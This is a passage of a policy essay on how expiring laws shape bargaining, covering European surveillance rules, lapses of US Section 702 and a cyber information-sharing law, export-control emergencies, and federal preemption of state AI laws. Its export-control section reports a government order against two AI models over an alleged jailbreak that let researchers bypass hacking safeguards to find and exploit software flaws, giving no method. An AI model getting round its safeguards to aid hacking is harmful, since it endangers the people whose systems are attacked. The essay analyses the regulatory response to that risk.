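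For the police, the moratorium was closer to a licensing requirement than to a complete ban. They could still use such a system to prevent or prosecute crime if the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, gave a favourable opinion. Courts and prosecutors acting in their judicial role did not need the Garante's opinion.

Italy did not adopt the promised law in time, and in 2023 parliament extended the moratorium to 31 December 2025. Unlike California's ban, Italy's therefore continued past its first end date. The EU was then still negotiating the AI Act, which gave Italian legislators a good reason to wait before writing their own rules.

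It is less clear whether Italy extended the moratorium beyond 2025. This matters less than it would have four years earlier, because EU law now covers much of what the ban did. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited the police from using real-time facial recognition to identify people in public places. The exceptions are looking for a missing person or a trafficking victim, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and finding a suspect in certain serious crimes.

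Even for those purposes, a member state must first pass a law that allows such use, and a court or an independent authority must normally approve each case in advance. If Italy's moratorium ends and parliament does nothing else, live facial recognition by the police stays illegal. Under both the AI Act and the Nice ruling, the default is that the police can't use the technology unless a law permits it.

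Italian police were not free to use live facial recognition even before the moratorium. In March 2021, nine months before parliament acted, the Garante rejected an interior ministry system for live facial recognition because it had no adequate legal basis. Parliament's ban made this restriction more visible and extended it to private companies.

The AI Act gives people less protection from other uses. Its prohibition does not apply to a shopping centre that scans its visitors' faces, though the GDPR generally forbids this unless the visitors explicitly consent or another exception applies. The prohibition also does not cover police searches of recorded images after the event. The AI Act classes these searches as high-risk, but the duties that come with that label will not apply until December 2027. Until then, national law and the Garante have to set the limits.

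### Do permissions last longer than bans?

| | France | California | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Permission for live analysis of camera images | Ban on facial recognition with body cameras | Ban on video surveillance with facial recognition |
| First end date | 31 March 2025 | 1 January 2023 | 31 December 2023 |
| Outcome | Lapsed, then returned; now runs to 31 December 2030 | Lapsed; attempts to restore it failed | Extended to 31 December 2025 |
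| If no rule is in force | Use is unlawful | State law allows use | EU law forbids most live use by police |

The French permission is the only one of the three that legislators have brought back after it lapsed. It has also expanded from particular events to places permanently at risk. The Californian ban expired on schedule, and the proposals to replace it became shorter.

So far, however, both bans have been in force for longer than the French permission. By December 2026, the permission had applied for a little over two and a half years in total, because of the long gap. California's ban lasted three years and Italy's at least four. The French permission will overtake both if it runs until the end of 2030.

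One possible explanation for the French extensions is that the people who benefit from surveillance are better organised than those it harms. Police forces, ministries and software companies have staff who track legislation and its deadlines. The harm to any one passer-by is small, and most will never know that software has analysed their movements. Campaign groups such as La Quadrature du Net represent them, but with far fewer resources.

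Commercial interests did not always prevail, however. When the Assemblée restored the police extension in July, it also approved an experiment that would have let shops use similar software against theft. The experiment would have run only until the end of 2027, with nearly the same safeguards. Retailers and companies that sell the software, such as Veesion, stood to benefit, and Paul Midy, a member of President Macron's party, had campaigned for it. The joint committee dropped the shop experiment and kept the one for the police.

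The police, unlike the shopkeepers, had a government that wanted the measure and could put it in its own bills. In the bargaining model's terms, the interior ministry had the support of a proposer. When one extension failed, the government could try again with the next suitable bill. The Italian case fits this explanation less well, because the government could have let the moratorium expire in 2023 but allowed parliament to prolong it.

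The default may also have affected how hard each side worked. French police lost a tool when the permission lapsed, which gave the ministry a reason to act, whereas Californian police only had to defeat other people's bills. Police in both places ended up with what they wanted despite the different defaults, possibly because they were well organised or because most legislators thought surveillance was worth its risks.

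Three cases cannot settle the question. The French software does not identify anyone, while both bans concern a technology that does, and legislators may reasonably be more willing to prolong the milder French measure. France also had another Olympics approaching, a reason for an extension that California lacked. A better test would include permissions whose beneficiaries are scattered and bans that a powerful industry wants to keep, because the two explanations predict different results in those cases. The EU's permission to scan private messages does not help distinguish them, because large companies and police forces both wanted it back.

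## Two US security laws that expired in 2025 and 2026

The French government could keep adding its surveillance permission to new bills until one passed. The US administration also wanted Congress to renew two security laws, on foreign surveillance and on sharing information about cyberattacks, but Congress let both expire. The foreign surveillance continued because a savings clause keeps existing court approvals in force for up to a year. The cyber law did not similarly protect what companies did after it expired, and Congress later renewed it retroactively.

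### What Section 702 allows

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. American companies such as AT&T and Microsoft must hand over the messages, as Defense One's *A powerful spying ability will sunset on Friday* (2026) explains. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025. The government says over 60% of the president's daily briefing draws on this material, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026).

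Foreign targets communicate with Americans, so the agencies also collect some Americans' messages. The FBI can search for those messages without a warrant, and most of the political dispute is about these searches. The FBI's count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. But the campaign group Demand Progress says the FBI used filtering tools to run some searches without keeping the records the law requires, so the true number is unknown. Defense One also reports a concern that AI tools could greatly expand what the government can learn from sensitive personal data.

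### Three deadlines in two months

Congress renewed Section 702 for two years in 2024 without requiring a warrant. When that period ended in April 2026, members still disagreed about whether to require one, so they extended the law first by ten days and then by about six weeks, to 12 June.

In return for the second extension, some senators secured a deal to declassify a secret court opinion on the programme within 15 days. The deal was a letter from the leaders of the Senate intelligence committee asking the administration to publish the opinion. Unlike the extension, the request was not binding. The opinion had still not appeared seven weeks later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), and it remained secret in early December.

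By early June, a three-year renewal with moderate reforms seemed possible. President Trump then chose Bill Pulte, the federal housing finance regulator, as acting director of national intelligence. Pulte had little intelligence experience and a reputation for using his post against the president's perceived enemies. AP (2026) reported that Democrats refused to support any renewal unless Trump withdrew the appointment. The appointment had some relevance to the law, because a director might misuse the data. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee and a supporter of the programme, called Pulte's possible access to it "a machine gun in the hand of a 5-year-old".

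A procedural vote in the Senate failed on 5 June, with seven Republicans joining the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 198 votes to 218. The bill needed two thirds of the votes but did not get even a simple majority. Roll Call's *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse* (2026) records that seven Democrats voted for it and 19 Republicans against. The House then left for recess, and Section 702 expired the next day.

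EPIC's *The FISA Section 702 Debate* (2026) disputes the claim that Pulte's appointment was the only reason. The vote count partly supports EPIC. The bill was 80 votes short of two thirds, and only Democrats could have supplied that many, but under a simple majority rule it would have passed if 11 of the 19 Republican opponents had changed sides. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that Pulte led the office only briefly and that Himes and other senior Democrats now want the law back, yet Congress still has not renewed it. The appointment probably explains why the law lapsed in June, but the disagreement about warrants better explains why it was still lapsed in December.

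### Why the surveillance continued

Under Section 702, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a yearly certification that sets out how agencies will choose targets, handle the data and search it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which works largely in secret, reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government can then issue directives ordering companies to hand over the targets' messages.

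The court approved the current certifications on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). Under a savings clause Congress wrote in 2008, any order, authorisation or directive "shall continue in effect until the date of the expiration". The surveillance can therefore continue until 17 March 2027, nine months after the law expired. How long it can continue depended on the court's calendar. If the certifications had been due for renewal in July, collection would have lost its legal basis within weeks.

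Before the lapse, some legislators doubted that the clause would be enough. Rick Crawford, who chairs the House intelligence committee, said that companies would lose their protection from lawsuits. But the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, points out that the clause expressly preserves this protection for companies that obey a directive. Himes objected that no court had ever tested the theory.

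The surveillance court had ruled on a very similar question in 2008, after Yahoo refused to obey a directive issued under the Protect America Act, the temporary law that preceded Section 702. The act expired while the case was pending. The court ruled that the act's savings clause kept the directive valid and that it could still order Yahoo to comply. An appeals court upheld the order but did not discuss whether the lower court still had jurisdiction. According to the Brennan Center, which campaigns for stronger privacy protections, Congress then made the clause clearer.

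The remaining risk was delay. A company that refuses can face fines of $250,000 a day, but it might hand over nothing while the court decides its challenge, which may take up to 30 days. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency, said the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk" but that it was irresponsible to accept a risk Congress could have reduced to zero.

Demand Progress' *Memo* (2026) adds that Section 702 also expired for about ten hours in April 2024, and that no public report has linked this to a gap in collection. That is somewhat reassuring, but companies had almost no time to react. News reports often describe the lapse in June as the first.

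### What the savings clause does not cover

After 17 March the government can't ask for a new yearly certification unless Congress restores the law. The agencies would generally need a separate court order for each target, with sworn facts showing probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They could hardly prepare hundreds of thousands of such applications, and many present targets would probably not qualify. The attorney general could still authorise surveillance in an emergency, as the Cato Institute (2026) notes, and approve monitoring of channels that only foreign powers use.

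It is less clear whether the agencies are allowed to add new targets under the existing certifications. Defense One described this as a more immediate concern than the expiry. If the agencies can't add targets, the programme will slowly lose value as existing targets change their accounts and phone numbers. Collection was still continuing in November, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it has shrunk. Next year's official statistics should include the number of targets in 2026, which would be the first useful figure.

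In June, senior Republican senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, who didn't want to rely on Congress alone, asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have the intelligence agencies look for other ways to collect the information and, if necessary, draft an executive order authorising the surveillance.

In November, three senior officials, including the director of national intelligence, asked Congress to restore Section 702 and warned that delay would put lives at risk. Some supporters hope to add it to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. As of 18 November, this was still undecided.

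### The cyber law's protection from lawsuits

A company that discovers a cyberattack may hesitate to warn others for fear of a lawsuit. A customer might claim that the company disclosed private data, or a regulator might suspect it of working too closely with competitors. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from both kinds of claim when they share signs of a threat with each other or the government. It also exempts the shared information from public disclosure laws.

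Sharing is voluntary, but companies must remove personal information before they share anything. Recent official reviews found no breaches of this rule, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026). Much of the sharing happens automatically through a government system that sends details such as malicious web addresses between machines.

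When this law expires, companies lose specific protections for sharing, and their lawyers have to judge whether other laws leave them exposed. Sharing does not itself become illegal, unlike scanning messages in the EU, which did. The act's savings clause covers only actions taken before the end date, so a company that warned others on 30 September 2025 stayed protected, but not one that found the same attack a day later. The clause in the surveillance law goes much further, because a directive from before the lapse also applies to messages sent months afterwards.

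### One senator's objection

| End date of the cyber law | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | Let it lapse for about six weeks, then extended it |
| 30 January 2026 | Let it lapse for four days, then extended it |
| 30 September 2026 | Extended it in advance |
| 11 December 2026 | Had not acted by 5 December |

Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports the same two gaps. Every extension so far has been part of a bill to fund the government. The most recent extension, to 11 December, was in a stopgap measure described in DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

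Few people in Washington oppose the law itself. The Trump administration wants a simple extension, and a House committee voted unanimously to renew the law until 2035. *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that 35 business groups have asked for a ten-year renewal. They argue that advanced AI systems can now find and exploit software flaws "at machine speed", so defenders have to share warnings faster. The House version of the defence bill includes a ten-year renewal, as does a draft of the Great American AI Act, which mainly concerns state AI laws.

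The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's Homeland Security Committee. He wants a long-term renewal to ban the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. His complaint is mostly about the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which he accuses of threatening free speech under President Biden. The agency and the law share the abbreviation CISA, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the two. Peters's second renewal bill and the House committee's bill would both rename the law.

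A committee chair can block a popular bill by not putting it to a vote. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul cancelled a committee meeting at which Peters expected members to consider renewal. The short extensions were harder for Paul to stop because they were part of funding bills that the government needed to stay open. But funding bills can be late, and in October 2025 the law stayed lapsed during a government shutdown unrelated to cybersecurity.

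Paul has not achieved his aim either. By October 2026 the proposed speech amendment was more than two years old, and talks with Peters had produced no agreement. Short extensions make it easy for both sides to wait. The stalemate may end in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul loses the chair.

### What companies did during the gaps

The Congressional Research Service warned that without the law, companies might share less information, leaving the government less informed about current threats. It also said the market for cybersecurity services "may collapse". It did not expect the government's automated system to stop working, because officials had begun building it under other legal powers.

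The observed effects were much milder. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose members share information about attacks. In October 2026, a year after the original expiry, Daniel had not seen "too much change" in sharing, but thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share. Government alerts had become less frequent, which Daniel attributed to cuts in staff and money rather than to the lapse.

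This is one person's impression of the whole year, and the law was in force for most of that year. Members of an established alliance are also the companies least likely to stop sharing warnings, because they already have agreements and routines. The impression would not cover a small hospital that never joined. Counts of shared warnings before, during and after each gap would be much better evidence.

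What the law achieves while in force is similarly uncertain. Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) credits the law with enabling a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group that broke into American telecoms networks. The FBI official it quotes praises the companies' cooperation, but they might have cooperated without the law.

### What retroactive renewal can repair

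President Trump signed the second extension on 3 February 2026. It applied retroactively from 30 September 2025, so it also protected what companies had shared during the gaps. But a company deciding in October whether to send a warning could not have known that Congress would make the protection retroactive.

Suppose that sending a warning is worth $10,000 to a company but, without legal protection, carries a 1% risk of a $5 million lawsuit, for an expected cost of $50,000. If the company thinks there is a 90% chance that Congress will restore the protection retroactively, the expected cost falls to $5,000 and the company sends the warning. If it thinks the chance is 70%, the expected cost is $15,000 and it doesn't send the warning. These figures are invented, but they show why companies may have kept sharing information after the law expired, since its broad support gave them good reason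 to expect Congress to restore the protection.

Retroactive renewal can't make up for warnings that nobody sent during the gap. It can also be unfair to third parties, who may lose valid claims over disclosures made in that period. And if companies come to expect retroactive renewal, a lapse does less harm and Congress has less reason to prevent the next one.

### Less damage and less pressure

The savings clause in the surveillance law affects bargaining in a similar way. In April, Demand Progress told congressional offices that the deadline was "not real for the program" and that supporters were using it to push through a renewal without reforms. Because the surveillance would continue, members could hold out for a warrant requirement at little risk.

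But the programme's supporters can hold out too, because at least until March they don't have to accept a warrant requirement to keep the surveillance going. In the bargaining model, the default outcome stays close to the old law for nine months and then suddenly becomes much stricter. Neither side has much reason to concede until that change is near.

Because of the savings clause, the Congress that let the law expire could also leave the negotiations and the consequences to the next one. The new Congress meets in January 2027 and will have about ten weeks to act before the certifications run out. Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) says that supporters of a warrant will then have more leverage. The group and 26 others therefore oppose adding the law to the defence bill, while Himes and Senator Mark Warner want to renew it before the new members arrive.

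The clause does not explain the whole delay. Congress has not agreed on a long-term renewal of the cyber law either, even though that law had no savings clause to cover new sharing by companies during its gaps. Congress ended both gaps fairly quickly, one after six weeks and the other after four days, but it did so in funding bills that it had to pass anyway. Even a disruptive lapse may lead only to another short extension.

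### A reporting law for AI developers

A law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents would probably also give those reports some protection. For cybersecurity, Congress has done these two things in separate laws. The 2015 act protects voluntary sharing, while a 2022 law requires certain companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments.

Suppose such an AI law expires on 30 September 2028 without a savings clause. On 1 October, a developer discovers that someone used its model in August to break into a hospital's network. The developer no longer has to tell the government. If it reports the break-in anyway, the hospital's patients might obtain the report and use it in court. The developer would be worse off if only the legal protection for reports had expired, because it would still have to report.

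A savings clause could keep both the duty and the protection in force for incidents that began before the lapse. It could also cover later incidents for a year if they involved a model released before the lapse. It would not cover models released after the lapse, which may well be the most capable. This gap is like the one for new surveillance targets under Section 702.

Retroactive renewal would work better for the protection of reports than for the duty to report. Congress can shield a report that a developer has already made, but it can't recover records that the developer deleted during the gap. The Constitution also forbids Congress to make failing to report a crime retroactively if it was legal at the time. Congress could demand late reports, but they would be useful only if developers had kept their records, so the savings clause should at least require developers to keep them.

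The effect on bargaining would also differ from that in the surveillance case. Section 702 is a permission, so its savings clause helps those who want to keep using it. A reporting law imposes a duty, and companies that dislike the duty would gain from a lapse. If the duty continued for another year, they would gain less and have less reason to block a renewal.

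## US export controls, from a lapsed statute to an order against an AI model

The senators who wanted an executive order to replace Section 702 had a precedent in export controls. Congress let the main export statute expire in 1994 and again in 2001, and presidents kept its rules in force by declaring national emergencies. A permanent law replaced this arrangement in 2018. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used that law to cut off foreigners' access to two AI models.

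### Emergencies in place of a statute

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many cover "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. After the Second World War, Congress kept granting the president the power to impose these controls for a few years at a time. The Export Control Act of 1949 was due to lapse in 1951, but Congress kept renewing it for almost twenty years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021).

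From the 1970s Congress often missed the deadline. When the statute lapsed in 1976, President Ford kept the controls in place under a 1917 law on trading with the enemy. Later presidents used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), which requires a declared emergency. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists the dates:

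| Export-control emergency began | Ended | Length |
|---|---|---|
| October 1983 | December 1983 | 2 months |
| March 1984 | July 1985 | 15 months |
| September 1990 | September 1993 | 3 years |
| June 1994 | April 2001 | Almost 7 years |
| August 2001 | Still in force in June 2026 | Almost 25 years |

IEEPA is meant for an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, but the emergency President Bush declared under it in 2001 consisted largely of Congress's failure to renew a law. His order found the threat in foreigners' unrestricted access to American technology, given that the Export Administration Act of 1979 had expired.

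Members of Congress had been arguing about the controls since the 1960s. Exporters complained that they were losing sales to European and Japanese competitors because American rules were stricter than those of allies, while others worried about military technology reaching hostile states. Since the rules stayed in force whatever Congress did, neither side had to compromise. The emergencies worked like the savings clause in the surveillance law, except that a president could extend them every year.

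That may be why each emergency lasted longer than the one before, but the end of the Cold War is another possible reason. The allies dissolved their joint system for restricting exports to communist countries in 1994, and it was no longer obvious which countries the controls were meant to target.

### What the country lost without a statute

The clearest effect of the lapse was weaker penalties. Under the 1979 act, a company that broke national security controls faced a civil fine of up to $100,000. Under IEEPA, the maximum in 1994 was $10,000, which would hardly deter a company from a sale worth millions. Prosecutors could still bring criminal charges. Congress revived the 1979 act from November 2000 to August 2001, in a law whose official title begins "To provide for increased penalties", but it did not raise IEEPA's own maximum substantially until 2006 and 2007.

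Commerce Department agents also lost the police powers that the 1979 act had given them and had to work as deputies of the US Marshals Service. The Congressional Research Service lists stronger law enforcement powers among the changes Congress made in 2018.

The lapse also made the law less certain, because a company accused of breaking the rules could argue that the rules had expired with the statute. One maker of laser mirrors tried this after selling to the Soviet Union during the 1976 lapse. A federal appeals court rejected the argument and upheld the convictions in *United States v. Spawr Optical Research* (1982), six years after the lapse. Until then, companies planning exports had to guess how the courts would rule.

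Exporters and officials could still work under this arrangement. Licensing continued, and companies knew from experience that the president would renew the emergency each August. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* describes the statute as "defunct" for most of two decades, but the regulations written under it remained in use the whole time.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 again gave the controls their own statute, this time without an expiry date. A transition provision, cited in a note in the U.S. Code (2020), kept existing rules, orders and licences in effect, so companies did not have to reapply for licences. Congress left a few sanctions from the 1979 act in place and told the president to enforce them under IEEPA. The emergency declared in 2001 is therefore still needed, though for a much smaller purpose.

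Removing the expiry dates ended the lapses, but it also took away Congress's regular occasion to update the law. The 2018 act now covers new technology as it appears, and officials decide how its terms apply to products its drafters had not seen.

### How a national emergency continues

With the National Emergencies Act of 1976, Congress tried to stop emergencies from lasting indefinitely. The journalist Little recounts that in 1973 a Senate committee found four old emergencies still in effect, including President Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933. Congress ended those four and set a procedure for new ones.

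A president begins a state of emergency by publishing a declaration and sending it to Congress. The declaration activates powers granted by other laws, not by the act itself, and the president must say which ones. According to the Brennan Center, more than 130 provisions are available, affecting matters such as communications networks and bank accounts.

The emergency then ends after a year unless, in the 90 days before the anniversary, the president publishes a notice continuing it. The notice can be short. On 3 November 2026, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended an emergency that President Carter had declared on 14 November 1979. Its explanation was that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the two countries were still carrying out agreements from 1981.

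Congress was supposed to provide the other limit. Under the original act, the House and Senate could end an emergency by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a bill in both houses and presenting it to the president. The ruling also invalidated the procedure for ending emergencies, and in 1985 Congress replaced it with a resolution the president can veto.

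A president can now keep an emergency in force against the wishes of both houses if 34 senators support it, because overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. In 2019 Congress voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in 2023, but President Biden signed that resolution.

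An expiry date does little to limit presidents if they can extend it alone. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* notes that every national emergency has a sunset clause on paper. Yet EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026) reports that the Brennan Center counted 51 emergencies in force on 5 November 2026. The oldest, on Iran, has lasted 47 years.

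Emergencies do sometimes end this way. The administration decided in July 2026 not to renew the one declared six years earlier over China's national security law in Hong Kong, according to CNA's *香港國安法觸發緊急狀態6年後 美國決定不再延長* (2026). A second Iranian emergency, from 1995, technically lapsed for about two months in 2018 because the renewal notice was late, apparently through an oversight. Congress did not have to agree in either case.

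Courts are more willing to limit how presidents use emergency powers than to question whether an emergency exists. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. Diamond (2026) points out in *One Emergency After Another* that judges often treat the declaration of an emergency as a political question they should not decide. Nearly 100 of the powers require only a declaration, so courts have little to review.

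### Proposals to reverse the default

*How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) argues that presidents have too often treated these powers as unlimited. EconoTimes reports that Somin and the legal scholar Joshua Braver want emergencies to end unless Congress passes a new law within 10 to 14 days, depending on whether it is in session. The Brennan Center would allow 30 days.

| | If nobody acts, the emergency ends after | Who must agree to continue it |
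|---|---|---|
| Current law | 1 year | The president |
| Somin and Braver | 10 to 14 days | House, Senate and president |
| Brennan Center | 30 days | Congress |

The earlier expiry matters less than what happens when Congress does nothing, shown in the last column. If either house could end an emergency by not acting, a president would need the support of both early on and might have to accept limits to get it. Somin would also restrict actions under IEEPA to 30 or 60 days without approval from Congress, and let courts examine whether the threat is unusual and extraordinary.

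The history of export controls suggests that these proposals could let controls lapse unintentionally. If Somin and Braver's rule had applied in 1994, the emergency declared that August would have ended by early September, and the controls would have ended with it unless Congress had passed a law. Perhaps Congress would have acted quickly, because the controls would actually have stopped. But in 2025 it let the cyber law lapse for six weeks, even though hardly anyone opposed the law. Sanctions on a hostile government could also lapse because of a dispute about something else.

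Reformers could reduce this risk by guaranteeing a prompt vote on whether to continue an emergency, so that a committee chair could not block it. They would also have to stop presidents from declaring the same emergency again every two weeks.

Republicans and Democrats have both supported such reforms. Republican Mike Lee and Democrat Richard Blumenthal backed a 2023 Senate bill requiring congressional approval, but it was referred to committee and went no further. Diamond expects President Trump to veto almost any bill that reduces presidential power. A reform that began with the next presidential term might meet less resistance, since neither party could be sure which party's president it would bind.

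Presidents continue to declare new emergencies. In August 2026, the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026) declared one concerning the electricity grid, relying on IEEPA.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government didn't need an emergency to restrict AI models in June 2026. Anthropic, an American AI company, had two new models built on the same system. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards to prevent its use for hacking. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards and was available only to a limited group of customers.

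On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreigners everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone because, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it could not exclude only foreigners at such short notice. Its other models stayed available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

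The government was apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Press reports cited by Mayer Brown say that another American company had warned officials that researchers could use a jailbreak to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. If so, foreign intelligence services might have been able to do the same.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) disputes that the risk was serious. The company said that the letter contained no details, that officials had offered only verbal evidence, and that the technique it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government published no evidence contradicting its account.

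On 26 June the department allowed certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. It withdrew the restrictions on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. In return, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

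### A permanent law with an uncertain reach

The letter cited two legal grounds, neither of which depends on a declared emergency. One was the section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. The other was an export regulation that lets the department tell an individual company it needs a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

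The proposed limits on emergencies would therefore have made no difference. The 2018 act has no end date, so Anthropic could not wait for an annual renewal to fail. To stop the order, someone had to persuade the department or a court, or get Congress to pass a law with enough votes to override a veto.

It is doubtful that the 2018 act reaches as far as the department assumed. Mayer Brown notes that this was the first time officials had applied the term "technology" in the export rules to a model as such, as distinct from the code and weights that make it up. They had also said in three opinions published between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators think it lacks that power now.

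The treatment of foreigners inside the United States was more familiar, because under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export to that person's country. But the company normally needs a licence only if sending the technology to that country would require one. A worldwide requirement covering every foreigner went much further, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the military intelligence rule in this way.

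A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers. The withdrawal may mean that no court ever rules on these questions. If so, the department could send a similar letter to another company, which would know little more about its rights than Anthropic did.

### Speed and the missing statute

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) concludes that without legislation on advanced AI, the government will improvise with powers designed for other purposes and give the affected company no due process. Bullock, who wants Congress to pass a revised version of a draft federal AI law, accepts that the order may have been justified but objects to how the government had to act. Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a "statutory process".

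There is a serious argument for giving the government a broad power. If a model helps attackers break into hospitals or power stations, a few days' delay could allow lasting damage, and Congress can't legislate in a few days. Nor can it list every dangerous capability in advance. Officials may also have good reason not to publish a jailbreak that others could copy. A broad power allowed the government to act on the day it decided there was a threat, and to relax the order two weeks later without waiting for a vote.

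This reply justifies a quick first order much better than it justifies what followed. Once the models were offline, the government had time to give Anthropic a written explanation, and an independent judge could have examined secret evidence in private, as courts already do for surveillance. A statute could let officials act within hours but require them to explain their decision within days.

Unexplained decisions also make people suspect the motives behind them. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the administration had already told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military contracts. Some observers saw the June order as further punishment. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its technology was. A written finding that outsiders could check would have helped settle the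 question, and would have protected officials if their concern was genuine.

Officials can also use the same discretion to loosen controls. In August the administration relaxed its AI export controls on the United Arab Emirates, and Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, found it unclear what the United States got in return. This matters for people who welcomed the June order because they want stricter control of AI, since officials who can impose a restriction in an afternoon can lift it just as quickly.

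The government does not always need a formal order. In June, OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because officials asked it to. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their most advanced models before release. After what happened to Anthropic ten days later, a company might well hesitate to refuse a request.

The talks between Anthropic and the department were one-sided, as the bargaining model would predict. If the talks failed, two of the company's main products would stay offline, just after it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. The government was under much less pressure, though American customers were losing access too. Anthropic eventually made commitments about future models, although the order had concerned a flaw in existing ones. It may have been willing to make them anyway,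 since it had already let the government test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

An expiry date would have changed those talks. If the law had ended the order after 14 days unless a court approved an extension, Anthropic could have refused any condition it disliked and waited for the order to expire on 26 June. To extend it, the government would have needed evidence good enough to convince a judge. It would have lost little if it had that evidence; otherwise, the models would have come back four days earlier and without the promises.

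## Temporary federal limits on state AI laws

Before the June export order, several states had already passed laws on advanced AI. Since 2025, members of Congress have argued about whether a federal law should override them, and for how long.

In a federation, an expiry date affects who makes the rules as well as what they are. If Congress passes nothing, or lets a preemption clause lapse, state law applies, and 50 legislatures can keep changing it. The default outcome can therefore become stricter while Congress is still negotiating. A developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rule for the whole country.

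This changes what industry's allies will accept. In the bargaining model, suppose one senator prefers a strictness of 20 and another prefers 70. Without state laws the default is 0, and the senator at 20 will accept a federal law of up to 40. Suppose instead that state laws have raised the default to 50, and that the senator at 20 values having one law instead of many at 15 points. That senator will then accept a federal law of up to 65. The senator at 70 has no reason to accept less than 50.

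### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, until 2035. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the ban would have covered laws that "limit," "restrict," or "regulate" AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, but not laws that made AI easier to use. The bill offered almost no federal rules in return.

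Supporters in the Senate tried to save the moratorium by shortening it to five years, but that compromise collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. The idea had more support than the vote suggests, because Ted Cruz, its leading Senate supporter, also voted for removal once the compromise had failed.

By November, Republicans were again circulating language to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They did not get it into that year's defence bill. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order did not itself suspend any state law, so the default still favoured the states.

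### What the 2026 draft would do

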